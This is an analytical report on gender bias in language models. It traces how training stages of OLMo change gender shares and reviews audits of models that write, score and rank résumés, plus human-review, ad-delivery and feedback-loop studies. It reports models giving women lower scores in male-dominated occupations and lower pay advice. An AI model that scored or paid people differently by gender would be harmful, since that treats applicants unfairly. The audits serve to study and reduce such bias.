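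Researchers need access to a model's training text to find out whether such choices copy it. Thaler and colleagues had access to Dolma, the text used to train OLMo 7B. They gave the model 23 openings about each of 220 occupations, such as "On a typical day, the surgeon", and collected 50 continuations of each opening under each of four sampling settings. They did the same with two later versions of the model, one fine-tuned on instructions and responses and the other also trained on people's or models' preferences between answers, generating more than 3 million texts in total.

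The table shows how far the female share of the generated texts was above or below the share in Dolma, in percentage points.

| Field of work | Base model | After instruction training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| Healthcare practitioners | −12.6 | +19.1 | +37.0 |
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
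| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| All occupations | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

The share of women in each occupation in the base model's texts correlated strongly with the share in Dolma under every prompt and sampling setting, as the frequency argument predicts. The model's texts also had a smaller share of women than Dolma, which Thaler and colleagues call amplification.

Here the female share fell in almost every field, which looks more like a general shift towards men than the bias amplification defined earlier. Amplification would raise the female share in mostly female occupations and lower it in mostly male ones.

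Part of the shift may also come from the counting method. The Dolma count included every gendered word, but the count of generated texts left out any that mixed male and female words. Suppose each text had two gendered words and each word had an independent 30% chance of being female. Then 9% of the texts would be entirely female and 49% entirely male, so only 16% of the remaining texts would be female. In practice, pronouns within a text tend to agree, which makes the effect smaller, but it could still explain some of the 8.5 points.

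After further training, the changes were much larger and in the opposite direction. Women gained least in construction and repair, so these traditionally male occupations remained the most male.

### OLMo 3 at four stages of training

Gadhia and colleagues followed a newer model, OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters, through four stages of training:

- The base model has only learned to predict the next word of its training text.
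- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on about 2.1 million examples of instructions and responses.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers, one preferred to the other.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check.

At each stage, the researchers asked for short life stories about workers in 15 occupations, with and without a university degree. Some prompts stated the worker's gender, and others let the model choose it. Across four sampling temperatures, which control how random the output is, each type of prompt produced 9,600 stories, for a total of 19,200.

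A second language model then labelled the gender of each main character. When the prompt stated a gender, the label matched it in 90.5% of stories and was the opposite gender in 5.5%. Some of those mismatches were probably labelling errors, so OLMo 3 rarely changed the stated gender.

When the prompt did not specify gender, the odds of a female character were higher at every later stage than in the base model. The last two columns convert the odds ratios into percentages for two imaginary occupations.

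| Stage | Odds of a female character, relative to base | 95% confidence interval | If the base share is 10% | If the base share is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | | 10% | 50% |
| SFT | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 20% | 70% |
| DPO | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 24% | 73% |
| RLVR | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 26% | 76% |

The base model clearly differs from the later versions, but the differences among the later versions are less certain because their intervals overlap. Some of the jump to 2.31 could also come from a change in the prompts, since the base model continued an unfinished text while the later versions followed an instruction. The three later versions had identical prompts, and the odds rose by a factor of only 1.36 from the first to the last.

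Occupation affected a character's gender far more than the stage of training did. The odds of a female character were roughly 1,200 times as high for a nurse as for a carpenter. A university degree doubled the odds, and higher temperatures lowered them. The regression assumes that each stage multiplies the odds by the same amount in every occupation, so these ratios can't show whether training weakened the stereotypes. The results for individual occupations are better evidence, and they show that the most male-dominated jobs remained the least likely to have female characters.

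Apart from those jobs, the models chose women more often than their share of the American workforce, and each later stage widened the difference. The base model already overrepresented women in nearly all of the 84 occupations the researchers had considered. Thaler and colleagues' base model had the opposite tendency. The two models trained on different data, and the prompts asked for different kinds of writing. A life story about someone's background, hopes and challenges may draw on text with more women in it than a sentence about a typical working day does.

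When the prompt stated a gender, further training made stories about men more varied in content, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. Stories about women became slightly more varied after supervised fine-tuning, but in later versions of the model their variety did not differ significantly from the base model's. A model can therefore choose women more often while writing less varied stories about them than about men.

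### Why later training departs from the frequencies

Gadhia and colleagues counted 2.41 million female words and 2.24 million male ones in OLMo 3's fine-tuning data. This 7.7% difference is far too small for word frequencies alone to explain why the odds more than doubled. Mentions of most of the 15 occupations were also mostly male, which would push the model in the opposite direction.

The count does not completely rule out copying. The researchers found the gender associated with each occupation by labelling users' messages, but fine-tuning usually trains a model to produce the responses. If the responses include a few stories with mostly female characters, those stories could strongly affect how the model answers requests for stories while hardly changing the total count. Comparing the model with one trained on the same data without the stories would test this explanation.

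Preference training can depart from the frequencies more directly, because its loss depends on the difference between a preferred answer and a rejected one. Suppose 45% of preferred answers and 35% of rejected answers describe a woman, the rest describe a man, and the two answers in a pair are independent. Then 29% of pairs have a woman in the preferred answer and a man in the rejected one, and 19% have the reverse. Training on these pairs tends to raise the probability of "she", even though most answers in both sets describe men.

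Thaler and colleagues found that the preferred answers in their model's preference data had an average gender imbalance of 12.8% towards men, compared with 20.4% for the rejected answers. They suggest that this difference helped increase the number of women in the model's output, but they did not retrain the model with balanced pairs to check.

Minimising average error therefore best explains how a model orders occupations by gender in pre-training, with nurses near the female end and carpenters near the male end. It doesn't determine how many women appear overall in a finished chatbot's output, because later training uses different data and, in some stages, a different objective. In both OLMo studies, later training raised the female share in most occupations but left much of the ordering in place. Konstantina Timoleon's 2025 thesis, which Gadhia and colleagues cite, also found that commercial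 and open models tended towards female characters compared with Swiss labour statistics, so the shift is not unique to OLMo.

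## Audits of language models that screen job applicants

A language model that screens job applicants evaluates real people instead of inventing characters, and an employer may act on the result. Researchers who audit these models disagree about whether the models favour women, men, or whichever gender is more common in the occupation.

### How an audit works

Economists test human employers by sending out made-up applications that are alike except for the applicant's name, then counting the replies. An audit of a language model works the same way. The researcher puts one résumé under a male name and a female name, asks the model to score each version, and repeats this many times because a model can answer the same prompt differently. The result is a simple difference:

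gender gap = average score with the female cue − average score with the male cue

These audits are gender-swap tests in which the model gives each applicant a score instead of an occupation label. Only the gender cue changes, so any gap in scores larger than random variation must come from that cue.

Employers often check their hiring with the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by another's. Real applicants differ in experience as well as gender, so a low ratio can have several causes. *How to detect bias in large language models*, from Knowledge at Wharton, describes a team that tried the ratio and found the results too imprecise to support strong conclusions. The team then changed only the names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts.

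Audits differ mainly in how they present résumés and how they indicate gender. Some ask the model to score one résumé at a time, while others ask it to choose between two. Some indicate gender through a first name, which may also suggest age, race or class. Others state the gender outright, which is clearer but less like a real application.

### The PNAS study of November 2026

In November 2026, researchers at Bocconi University in Milan published *Automating inequality?* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They audited language models on both writing and assessing résumés, because applicants use the models for the first task and employers use them for the second. *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024), by Armstrong, Liu and colleagues, had combined the same two tasks in an audit of GPT-3.5.

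The Bocconi team registered its plan in advance. In *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024), a model would write each CV from a prompt that described the job seeker as a woman, described the job seeker as a man, or didn't mention gender.

In a Russian news report, *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, Antipov (2026) identifies the six models as OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, xAI's Grok 4.1, Mistral's Large 3 and DeepSeek's version 3.2. Each model wrote 60 résumés for each of 98 occupations in the American labour market, for a total of 35,280.

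The models more often described women as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties, which seldom lead to promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a classifier they trained could predict with 81% accuracy which gender each résumé was for.

That figure is higher than the 65.5% to 68.2% that De-Arteaga and colleagues' models reached on scrubbed biographies written by people, although the texts and classifiers differ. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) notes that the researchers assigned gender at random. The applicants were invented, so differences between real careers can't explain any of the gender signal in these résumés, though they might explain some of it in the biographies.

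Stanford University (2025) describes a similar result from a study in *Nature*. When ChatGPT wrote résumés for hypothetical women and men, it made the women younger and less experienced. It also rated older men higher, even when the initial information was the same.

### Opposite gaps that cancel

The Bocconi researchers also had the models score the résumés for suitability. Antipov gives these differences between women's and men's scores:

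| Occupations | Women's scores compared with men's |
|---|---|
| Up to 10% women | About 2.7% lower |
| More than 80% women | Higher by a similar amount |
| All 98 occupations | Almost no difference |

In SMC España's collection of expert comments, *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School says the models mirror the labour market, penalising both women and men in occupations where their gender is the minority. He adds that a model can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation.

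The total gap has two parts, which the study's design separates. Write S(a, b) for the average score of résumés written for gender a and labelled as gender b:

S(woman, woman) − S(man, man) = [S(woman, woman) − S(woman, man)] + [S(woman, man) − S(man, man)]

The first bracket measures the effect of the label by comparing the same résumés under two labels. The second measures the effect of the wording by comparing résumés written for women with résumés written for men, all labelled as men. Antipov reports that both mattered. A woman could therefore lose points when a model wrote her résumé and again when a model scored it.

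Even a 2.7% gap in scores can affect who advances, because screening turns scores into a yes or no. In the study's simulated hiring, the probability of passing the first filter was 4.8 percentage points lower for women than for men in occupations with less than 10% women.

A small score gap can have an effect of this size. Suppose, for example, that men's scores average 75 and women's average 2.7% lower, at about 73, both with a standard deviation of 10.

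| Share of men who pass | Share of women who pass | Difference | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42% | 8 points | 84% |
| 20% | 14.8% | 5.2 points | 74% |

With the stricter filter, the difference in percentage points is smaller, but the woman's relative chance is lower. The same 2.7% would cause a larger proportional loss if an employer interviewed only the top few applicants.

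The models also recommended pay. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, they suggested 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with especially large pay gaps between men and women, the difference could reach about $186. Carrasco Farré points out that the average difference is far below the real pay gap.

Unlike the scores, the pay advice did not average out to zero. That is still compatible with models copying patterns in their training text, since men earn more than women in most occupations. An earlier audit, *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024), found a similar tendency in one of two models. It compared the salaries that the models recommended for the same biographies under different names in 28 occupations. Llama 3's recommendations differed significantly by gender in 12 occupations and were lower for women in all of those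 except poet. GPT-3.5's differed significantly in only four. In 28 tests at the usual 5% threshold, four or more significant differences would appear by chance about one time in twenty, so the evidence for GPT-3.5 is much weaker.

The Bocconi team repeated the pay test with male and female names in place of a stated gender. In occupations with large pay gaps, five of the six models still recommended lower pay for women, but GPT 5.4 tended to recommend higher pay for them. An audit that uses only names or only stated gender can therefore give an incomplete picture of a model.

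These were controlled experiments in English, based on the American labour market. They didn't follow real applicants, so they can't show how many women an employer's software has rejected.

### Telling a model to be neutral

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to ignore gender. Many companies rely on such instructions, but according to Carrasco Farré, they had almost no effect. Telling the models to favour women raised their scores by more than 20%, over seven times the gap it would need to correct. Antipov reports that the increase occurred whatever the occupation, including in mostly female occupations, where women already scored higher.

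One likely reason for both results is that neither instruction specifies how much gender has affected a particular score. A model that has learned to associate "she" with nursing may not have a separate gender bonus to subtract. A request to favour women is easier to follow because the model only has to raise the score. The small effect of asking for neutrality resembles the earlier result for Llama-3.1 on biographies, where a prompt prefix slightly widened the gap.

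Giving the models detailed facts about a candidate's education and experience worked better for writing résumés. Those written for men and women became more alike, presumably because the models had less to invent. But the bias in scoring remained.

Another option is to hide the applicant's gender. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* concludes that masking demographic details can reduce unfair treatment, but still recommends monitoring results by group. The 81% figure supports monitoring, because masking removes only the effect of the label. If a language model wrote the résumé, the wording will often still reveal the gender it was written for.

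### Audits that find women favoured

Several other teams found that models favored women overall. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, score about 361,000 résumés one at a time. The models gave women higher scores. The team's VoxDev summary, *AI in hiring* (2025), adds that the models disadvantaged Black men, so the average for men does not show a difference by race.

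In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. In *JobFair*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that seven of ten models scored men's résumés significantly lower than women's in at least one industry. This bias, which they call "reverse gender hiring bias", was clearest in healthcare.

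In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) asked 22 models to choose between two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's. Each pair was shown twice, with the names swapped the second time, so any difference in quality between the CVs cancelled out. All 22 models favoured the female names. Many also tended to choose whichever CV came first.

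The most detailed of these audits is by Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*. They built candidate profiles for 177 occupations from American labour data, sampling each person's education, experience and skills from the range typical of the job. GPT-4o turned the profiles into résumés and was instructed to leave out names, pronouns and other demographic references. A short block of text then stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status. Each model tested made 70,800 choices between two candidates with different qualifications.

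The audit's regression estimates how much each difference between two candidates changes the log-odds of selection. All 20 models with instruction training favoured women. In the pooled results, they selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, or about 53 times in 100. An extra year of education had about the same effect. In the audit's benchmark, a review of 169 correspondence experiments, human employers favoured women by 4%.

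### Audits that find men favoured or a split by occupation

Sugat Chaturvedi and Rochana Chaturvedi reached a different result with 332,044 real job ads from an Indian government portal. eWeek reports that they ran more than 40 million simulations in which mid-sized open models chose between a man and a woman with equal qualifications. Most of the models recommended men more often, especially for better-paid jobs. As in the Bocconi study, the models recommended women less often in male-dominated occupations and more often in those associated with women.

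Some screening software uses retrieval systems instead of asking a chatbot to judge applicants. These systems convert each résumé and job description into numbers and rank the résumés by how closely they match the job description. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* describes a simulation in which some of these systems discriminated significantly by gender and race, with Black men especially affected.

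| Audit | Models | Task | Main result for gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bocconi study | 6 | Score one résumé | Near zero overall, follows female share |
| An, Huang and colleagues | 5 | Score one résumé | Women favoured |
| *JobFair* | 10 | Score résumés | Women favoured, most clearly in healthcare |
| Rozado | 22 | Choose between two | Women favoured by every model |
| Wang, Shen and Thaler | 20 with instruction training | Choose between two | Women favoured by every model |
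| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | 6 | Choose between two | Men favoured by most models, follows occupation |

### What could reconcile the results

The occupations included in an audit can determine whether the average gap favors men or women. Suppose a model scores women 2.7% lower than men in mostly male occupations, 2.7% higher in mostly female ones and the same in the rest. The average gap would be −1.1% in an audit of ten mostly male occupations, two mostly female ones and eight others. With two mostly male occupations and ten mostly female ones, it would be +1.1% for the same model. Carrasco Farré suggests that earlier studies contradicted one another because opposite gaps cancelled out in their averages.

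The choice of occupations can't explain all the differences between audits. Wang, Shen and Thaler estimate that instruction-trained models favour women even in the occupations with the fewest women, so no selection from the 177 occupations they studied would be likely to produce an average that favours men.

Measured bias also depends on whether a model scores candidates or chooses between them. If a model always rates the woman half a point higher than an otherwise equal man, their scores look almost equal, but the model will choose her every time. *FAIRE* (2025) tested the same models with both scoring and ranking. For Llama 3.3 70B, men's and women's scores differed by no more than 0.08. When the model ranked candidates, women's average position was 1.38 and men's was 1.62. If each ranking had two candidates, as these averages imply, the woman came first 62% of the time.

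This may help explain why the Bocconi study found almost no average gap when models scored applicants individually, while Rozado and Wang, Shen and Thaler found a clear gap when models chose between applicants. However, An, Huang and colleagues found that individual scores favoured women, and Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found that choices favoured men. *FAIRE* reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave women slightly higher scores but ranked men higher. The task can affect the size of a gap, but it doesn't consistently shift the result towards one gender.

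Order effects also make audit results harder to interpret. A model that always chose the first CV would select men and women equally often once the researcher swapped the names, so it would look neutral without having compared the candidates. Wang, Shen and Thaler found no significant order effect across their models, but their candidates had different qualifications that the models could use to choose between them. Position can have more influence when two CVs are equally good.

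The kind of model is a weaker explanation for why the results differ. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi tested mid-sized open models, but Wang, Shen and Thaler included open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and found that those favoured women too. The pattern by pay also differed. In the American data, women's advantage grew with the occupation's hourly wage, while in the Indian data the preference for men was strongest in better-paid jobs.

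The remaining difference between the audits is their setting. The Indian audit used real ads, whose wording may itself suggest a man or a woman, and its applicants were equal by design, so only the ad and the applicant's gender could affect the result. The American audit used standardised job requirements and full résumés. Its block of text about gender, race and disability resembles an equal-opportunity form, which might prompt a model to apply its training about discrimination. Running the Indian ads with American résumés, and the reverse, would separate the effect of the country from that of the format. Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026), at the University of Guanajuato in Mexico, are also studying bias in hiring models.

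Models also change. The Bocconi team tested newer versions than the other audits did, and the strongest models of December 2026 are newer still.

### Two patterns with different causes

A model's treatment of women can be written as a straight line:

advantage for women = general preference + slope × female share

The average-error argument predicts a positive slope. If "she" makes nurse a more likely occupation and surgeon a less likely one, a model that carries this association into its scores will rate women higher for nursing and lower for surgery. The argument gives no reason to expect a general preference for one gender, because favouring the same gender in every occupation would not help a model reproduce the frequencies in its data.

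The Bocconi results fit the argument well, with a positive slope and almost no general preference. Wang, Shen and Thaler provide a better test because they compared models before and after instruction training. The table below shows women's estimated advantage, based on their regression, in the occupations with the lowest and highest female shares, at average wages and employment.

| Models | Lowest female share | Highest female share |
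|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained only | −0.1% | +5.3% |
| With instruction training | +10.6% | +14.9% |

The pre-trained models' preference for women rises with the share of women in an occupation, and the slope is statistically significant. But the models don't penalise women in occupations where women are rare, so they show only half of the predicted pattern. After instruction training, women have a large advantage across all occupations. The slope is no longer significant, although the data aren't sufficient to establish that it changed.

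The paper's title refers to amplification, and women's overall advantage did grow about fivefold with instruction training. But the pre-trained models chose almost at random, and instruction training also made them respond three to four and a half times as strongly to education, experience and skills. Much of the growth in women's advantage could therefore come from the models making more decisive choices.

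Training raised women's advantage by a similar amount across occupations, while the slope stayed about the same or fell. If training had only multiplied every existing preference by four, the advantage would still be near zero in the most male occupations, and the slope would be about four times as steep. Training seems instead to have added a new preference on top of the old pattern, much as later training raised the share of women in OLMo's stories while leaving carpenters mostly male.

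Gaebler and colleagues had proposed that the preference comes from later training meant to correct bias. Wang, Shen and Thaler looked for evidence of this in the instruction data for OLMo 3. Within the safety portion, 5.8% of examples mentioned gender, 5.1% race and 4.6% disability. The gap was wider among examples that argued for a group's equal standing, where disability had 34% fewer than gender and 40% fewer than race. The models favoured women and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones, which suggests a link to the training data. However, three groups are too few to establish a cause, and the team did not retrain a model on different data.

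*JobFair* also tested whether bias shrinks when a résumé gives more information. For eight of the ten models, the bias stayed about the same regardless of the résumé's length. This is evidence against statistical inference as the main cause of those models' preference for women.

The Bocconi finding that the scoring bias persisted despite detailed facts raises the same doubt about the slope. The average-error argument can partly account for this finding. More text helps a model determine which job a person has, but the training data contains no correct suitability score, so even a very detailed résumé leaves some uncertainty.

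Training a model to reduce average error explains why it would guess that a woman is unlikely to be an electrician, but doesn't directly explain why it would rate a woman with an electrician's résumé as less suitable. The rarity of female electricians might be lowering the model's rating, or the model might have learned from text in which people express doubts about them. Either would produce a rating gap that varies with the share of women in an occupation. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to change how often women appear as electricians in the training text without changing what the text says about them, but the audits only examine finished models.

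### Auditing each occupation separately

An overall average shows whether a model favours women in general, but a female electrician who is scored unfairly low gains nothing from higher scores for female nurses. Carrasco Farré therefore recommends that audits under the European Union's AI Act, which classes recruitment software as high-risk, examine each profession separately. Wang, Shen and Thaler note that both this law and New York City's rules on automated hiring focus on aggregate discrimination.

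Pooling results across positions has also hidden racial disparities in audits. *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026) reports on a Stanford-led study of pymetrics, a hiring platform. Earlier audits had pooled the results and found no significant racial disparities. The researchers compared applicants for each position and calculated that, if Asian candidates had matched the selection rate of whichever group did best, about 29,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

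Reporting results separately for each model and occupation requires more data. Suppose that scores vary by 8% from one résumé to another, and that half of the 60 résumés for each model and occupation describe women. The margin of error for one model in one occupation would be about 4 percentage points, too wide to detect a gap of 2.7%. Pooling six models would reduce the margin to about 1.7 points. Scoring each résumé under both genders is more efficient, because differences between résumés then cancel out.

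Testing many occupations also produces false alarms. With 98 occupations and a 5% significance threshold, about five would show a significant gap even if the model ignored gender. An auditor can limit this by reporting every occupation with its margin of error, along with the general preference and the slope across all occupations. A slope estimated from 98 occupations is much harder to attribute to chance than a gap in a single occupation.

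## Effects on people, deployed systems and later data

When software scores or ranks job applicants, a person usually makes the final decision. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. The reviewer might correct a classifier's gender gap, leave it unchanged or add a different one.

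### Choosing surgeons with a classifier's help

Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, tested this with online biographies. They rebuilt the dataset using De-Arteaga and colleagues' method, hid names as well as they could, and chose three pairs of occupations that classifiers often confuse: attorney and paralegal, surgeon and physician, and professor and teacher. Each participant saw eight biographies, four from each occupation in a pair, with equal numbers of men and women, and had to pick the four who were, for example, surgeons.

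The study collected 38,400 judgements from crowdworkers in the United States in 2019. Some participants worked alone. Others saw recommendations, which they could ignore, from a bag-of-words classifier, a neural network or a program that chose at random. The screen looked the same in all three cases.

People working alone identified 61% of the surgeons. They identified 68% with the neural network's advice and 74% with the bag-of-words model's, although the network was more accurate on its own (89% against 82%). The table gives the gaps in true positive rate (TPR) between women and men in percentage points, with an asterisk marking those that were statistically significant.

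| Who chose | Paralegal | Surgeon | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | +9* | −6 | +10* |
| Neural network alone | +11* | −7* | +3 |
| People with the neural network | +3 | −3 | +2 |
| Bag of words alone | +23* | −16* | +4 |
| People with the bag of words | +15* | −16* | +7 |
| People with random advice | +7 | −13* | +3 |

People who used the bag-of-words model had large gaps for the same two occupations as the model did. People who used the neural network had no significant gap in any occupation. Peng and colleagues describe the network as unbiased, but their results show significant gaps for paralegals, surgeons and physicians. The participants therefore did not simply copy the gaps of the model they used.

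Part of the difference comes from which mistakes people accepted. In the surgeon task, people followed wrong recommendations from the bag-of-words classifier 81% of the time, compared with 65% for the network and 56% for random advice. Peng and colleagues suggest that people find the simpler classifier's choices easier to make sense of because it relies on individual words. This remains a guess, since participants saw only the recommendations, not the reasons for them.

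The random advice carried no information about gender or occupation, yet people who received it had a gap of −13 points for surgeons. The task included about 400 female and 400 male surgeons, so each human gap has a margin of error of roughly 7 points, and the change from −6 to −13 could be chance. The change from −6 to −16 with the bag of words is only a little larger. There is better evidence that the two classifiers affected people differently, since their users' gaps differed by 12 points for paralegals and 13 for surgeons.

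### Showing people the words behind a prediction

Reviewers might overrule a recommendation if they could see that it rested on "she" or "husband". Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) tested this idea in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Their 600 participants labelled 14 biographies as professor or teacher and earned a bonus for each correct answer.

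Everyone saw the same recommendations with different explanations. One group saw highlights on words related to the task, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". Another saw highlights on words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and less obvious ones like "dance" and "engineering". A third group saw no highlights. The highlights came from two real classifiers with separate vocabularies, and the researchers chose biographies on which both classifiers gave the same answer.

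They also chose which recommendations would be wrong. The recommendations were right for 8 of the 14 biographies, and the other six all followed the stereotype: they labelled a female professor as a teacher or a male teacher as a professor. The table compares the recommendations with the answers of people who saw no highlights.

| Error | Recommendations | People without highlights |
|---|---|---|
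| Female professor labelled teacher | 75% | 41.3% |
| Male professor labelled teacher | 0% | 21.9% |
| Male teacher labelled professor | 75% | 58.9% |
| Female teacher labelled professor | 0% | 39.9% |

The classifier's gap was 75 points in each direction, and the participants' gap was about 19. Participants overruled much of the stereotyped advice, though they also introduced errors. Nobody judged these biographies without advice, so the experiment can't show how much of the 19-point gap came from the recommendations. Some or all of it may have come from the biographies themselves. A classifier that used only task-related words had labeled three of the four female professors as teachers, so their texts probably read like teachers' biographies.

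Highlighting gendered words cut the gender gap in professors mislabelled as teachers from 19.3 to 9.7 percentage points. Highlighting task-related words widened the gaps because people accepted more of the stereotyped advice. Neither kind of highlight significantly changed people's accuracy, which averaged 59.5% without highlights, 56.9% with task-related ones and 58.0% with gendered ones.

The gendered highlights changed the direction of people's errors. Participants who saw them became more likely to call a woman a professor, whether or not she was one. According to Gallaga's summary in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, they were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the advice than people who saw task-related highlights, but their corrections were no more accurate. Participants who thought the system least fair rejected 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% among those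 who thought it fairest.

Scrubbed classifiers can't highlight "she", so their explanations will tend to look relevant to the job. Schoeffer and colleagues found that people overrule predictions least when the explanations look relevant. This is a problem because scrubbed classifiers still have gender gaps.

In the newest of these experiments, described by the University of Washington, 528 people chose between equally qualified applicants for 16 jobs with simulated AI advice. The study tested race among men, not gender. Participants chose white and non-white men at equal rates when they had no advice or neutral advice. They favoured whichever group the advice favoured when it was moderately biased, and followed it about 90% of the time when it was severely biased.

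These participants resisted the recommendations less than those who judged biographies, perhaps because the candidates were equally qualified and their résumés gave no reason to disagree. Someone judging a biography can reject the label "nurse" after reading that the candidate "performs operations". Human review is therefore likely to help least in close cases, where a gender cue also has the most influence on a classifier.

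### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known example from a company is a recruiting program that Amazon built and abandoned. Reuters reported in October 2018, citing five unnamed people familiar with the project, that a team had been developing software since 2014 that rated applicants from one to five stars. The team trained it on résumés Amazon received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the program did not rate applicants for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way.

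According to the report, the program marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers made it neutral to those terms but couldn't be sure it wouldn't penalize others, and Amazon later disbanded the team. The sources said recruiters had looked at the program's recommendations but hadn't relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

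The account fits the results from the biography classifiers, where proxies for gender remained after researchers deleted the explicit cues. But it comes from a news report based on anonymous sources. Amazon published no data, error rates or gender-swap tests, so outsiders cannot tell how large the penalty was or whether it kept any applicant from being hired.

The usual explanation, that most of the résumés came from men, is also incomplete. Suppose 1,000 people applied, 100 of their résumés contained "women's", and the company hired 10% of those 100 applicants and 10% of the rest. Penalising the word would then not help a classifier predict who was hired. A classifier would learn to penalise the word only if it were linked to the label. Past recruiters might have rejected more women, women might have applied for different jobs, or the program might have scored applicants by their resemblance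 to earlier, mostly male ones. It isn't clear from the Reuters report which of these happened.

### Who sees a job advert

Outside researchers can test an advertising platform more directly, because anyone can buy an advert and see statistics on who received it. A platform such as Facebook chooses which members of the advertiser's audience see each advert, partly by predicting who will engage with it. An earlier study found that Facebook showed adverts for jobs such as lumberjack and taxi driver to audiences skewed by gender and race, even when the advertiser targeted a balanced audience. The organisation AlgorithmWatch replicated this finding with European users.

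A platform could answer that more men than women are qualified to be lumberjacks, and American law allows job adverts to favour people with genuine qualifications for the work. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed a test that removes this defence. They ran two adverts at the same time for jobs that need similar qualifications but have different workforces. One pair advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at Instacart, where most are women. The measure is a difference:

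skew = women's share of the audience for the Instacart advert − women's share of the audience for the Domino's advert

If the platform considered only who could do the job, the two shares should be about equal. The comparison also rules out other explanations. More men might be online that day, or other advertisers might pay more to reach women. Either would lower the share of women who see a job advert even if the platform ignored gender, but it would affect both adverts alike.

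The adverts were for real vacancies. On Facebook, the researchers found a statistically significant gender skew that qualifications couldn't explain. They found none on LinkedIn, though the test may have missed one. The contrast suggests that a platform can deliver job adverts without reproducing the gender split of each employer's workforce.

The audit is stronger evidence about a deployed system than the Amazon report because it made a controlled comparison on a live platform. But auditors see only the results, not how the system produced them. Facebook's system might have learned that women click on Instacart adverts more often, in which case the average-error argument would apply to clicks, or it might have responded to something in the adverts themselves. The audit dates from 2021 and doesn't describe either platform as it is now.

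### When many employers use the same model

An applicant whom one employer overlooks can apply to another, but this may not help if both use the same software. The bag-of-words classifier missed 45.5% of female surgeons and 29% of male ones. If five employers used classifiers with these error rates that made mistakes independently, all five would miss about 2% of the women and 0.2% of the men. If all five used the same classifier on the same biographies, they would all miss the same 45.5% of the women and 29% of the men.

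Some evidence of this comes from real applications, though it concerns race and overall rejection, not gender. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* describes a study in which applicants were rejected from every job they applied for more often than independent decisions would predict. In data from the largest previous study of hiring outcomes, by contrast, the rate of total rejection was close to what independent decisions would predict.

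### Feeding one round's output into the next

Decisions made with a classifier can also become data for later decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues proved that a gap can compound an imbalance, then simulated repeated rounds in which the people the classifier finds in one pool of candidates form the next pool.

As before, π is women's share of the pool and T_w is their TPR. The gap is the women's rate minus the men's, so the men's rate is T_w − gap, and

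women's share of the next pool = π × T_w ÷ [π × T_w + (1 − π) × (T_w − gap)]

The formula printed in the paper adds the gap, while the formula used here subtracts it. Adding it contradicts the paper's own definition. For surgeons, π is 0.146, T_w is 0.545 and the gap is −0.165, so subtracting gives 0.0796 ÷ 0.6859, the same 11.6% as before. The printed sign would give 19.7%, which would mean that women's share rose because the classifier missed them more often. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that the imbalances grow over ten rounds, so the error is probably in the printed formula, not the simulation.

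The next table repeats the calculation with the same two rates, starting from 1,000 surgeons. These rates come from the bag-of-words model, but the published simulation used the recurrent network.

| Rounds | Women's share | Surgeons left in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.6% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 11.6% | 686 |
| 2 | 9.2% | 474 |
| 5 | 4.4% | 161 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 28 |

The last column, which the published simulation doesn't track, shows the simulation's main assumption, that anyone the classifier misses leaves for good and nobody new arrives. That could describe one recruitment process with several automated stages, but not a profession. If instead half of each pool were newcomers, 14.6% of them women, and the other half were people found in the previous round, women's share would fall to about 12% and stay there.

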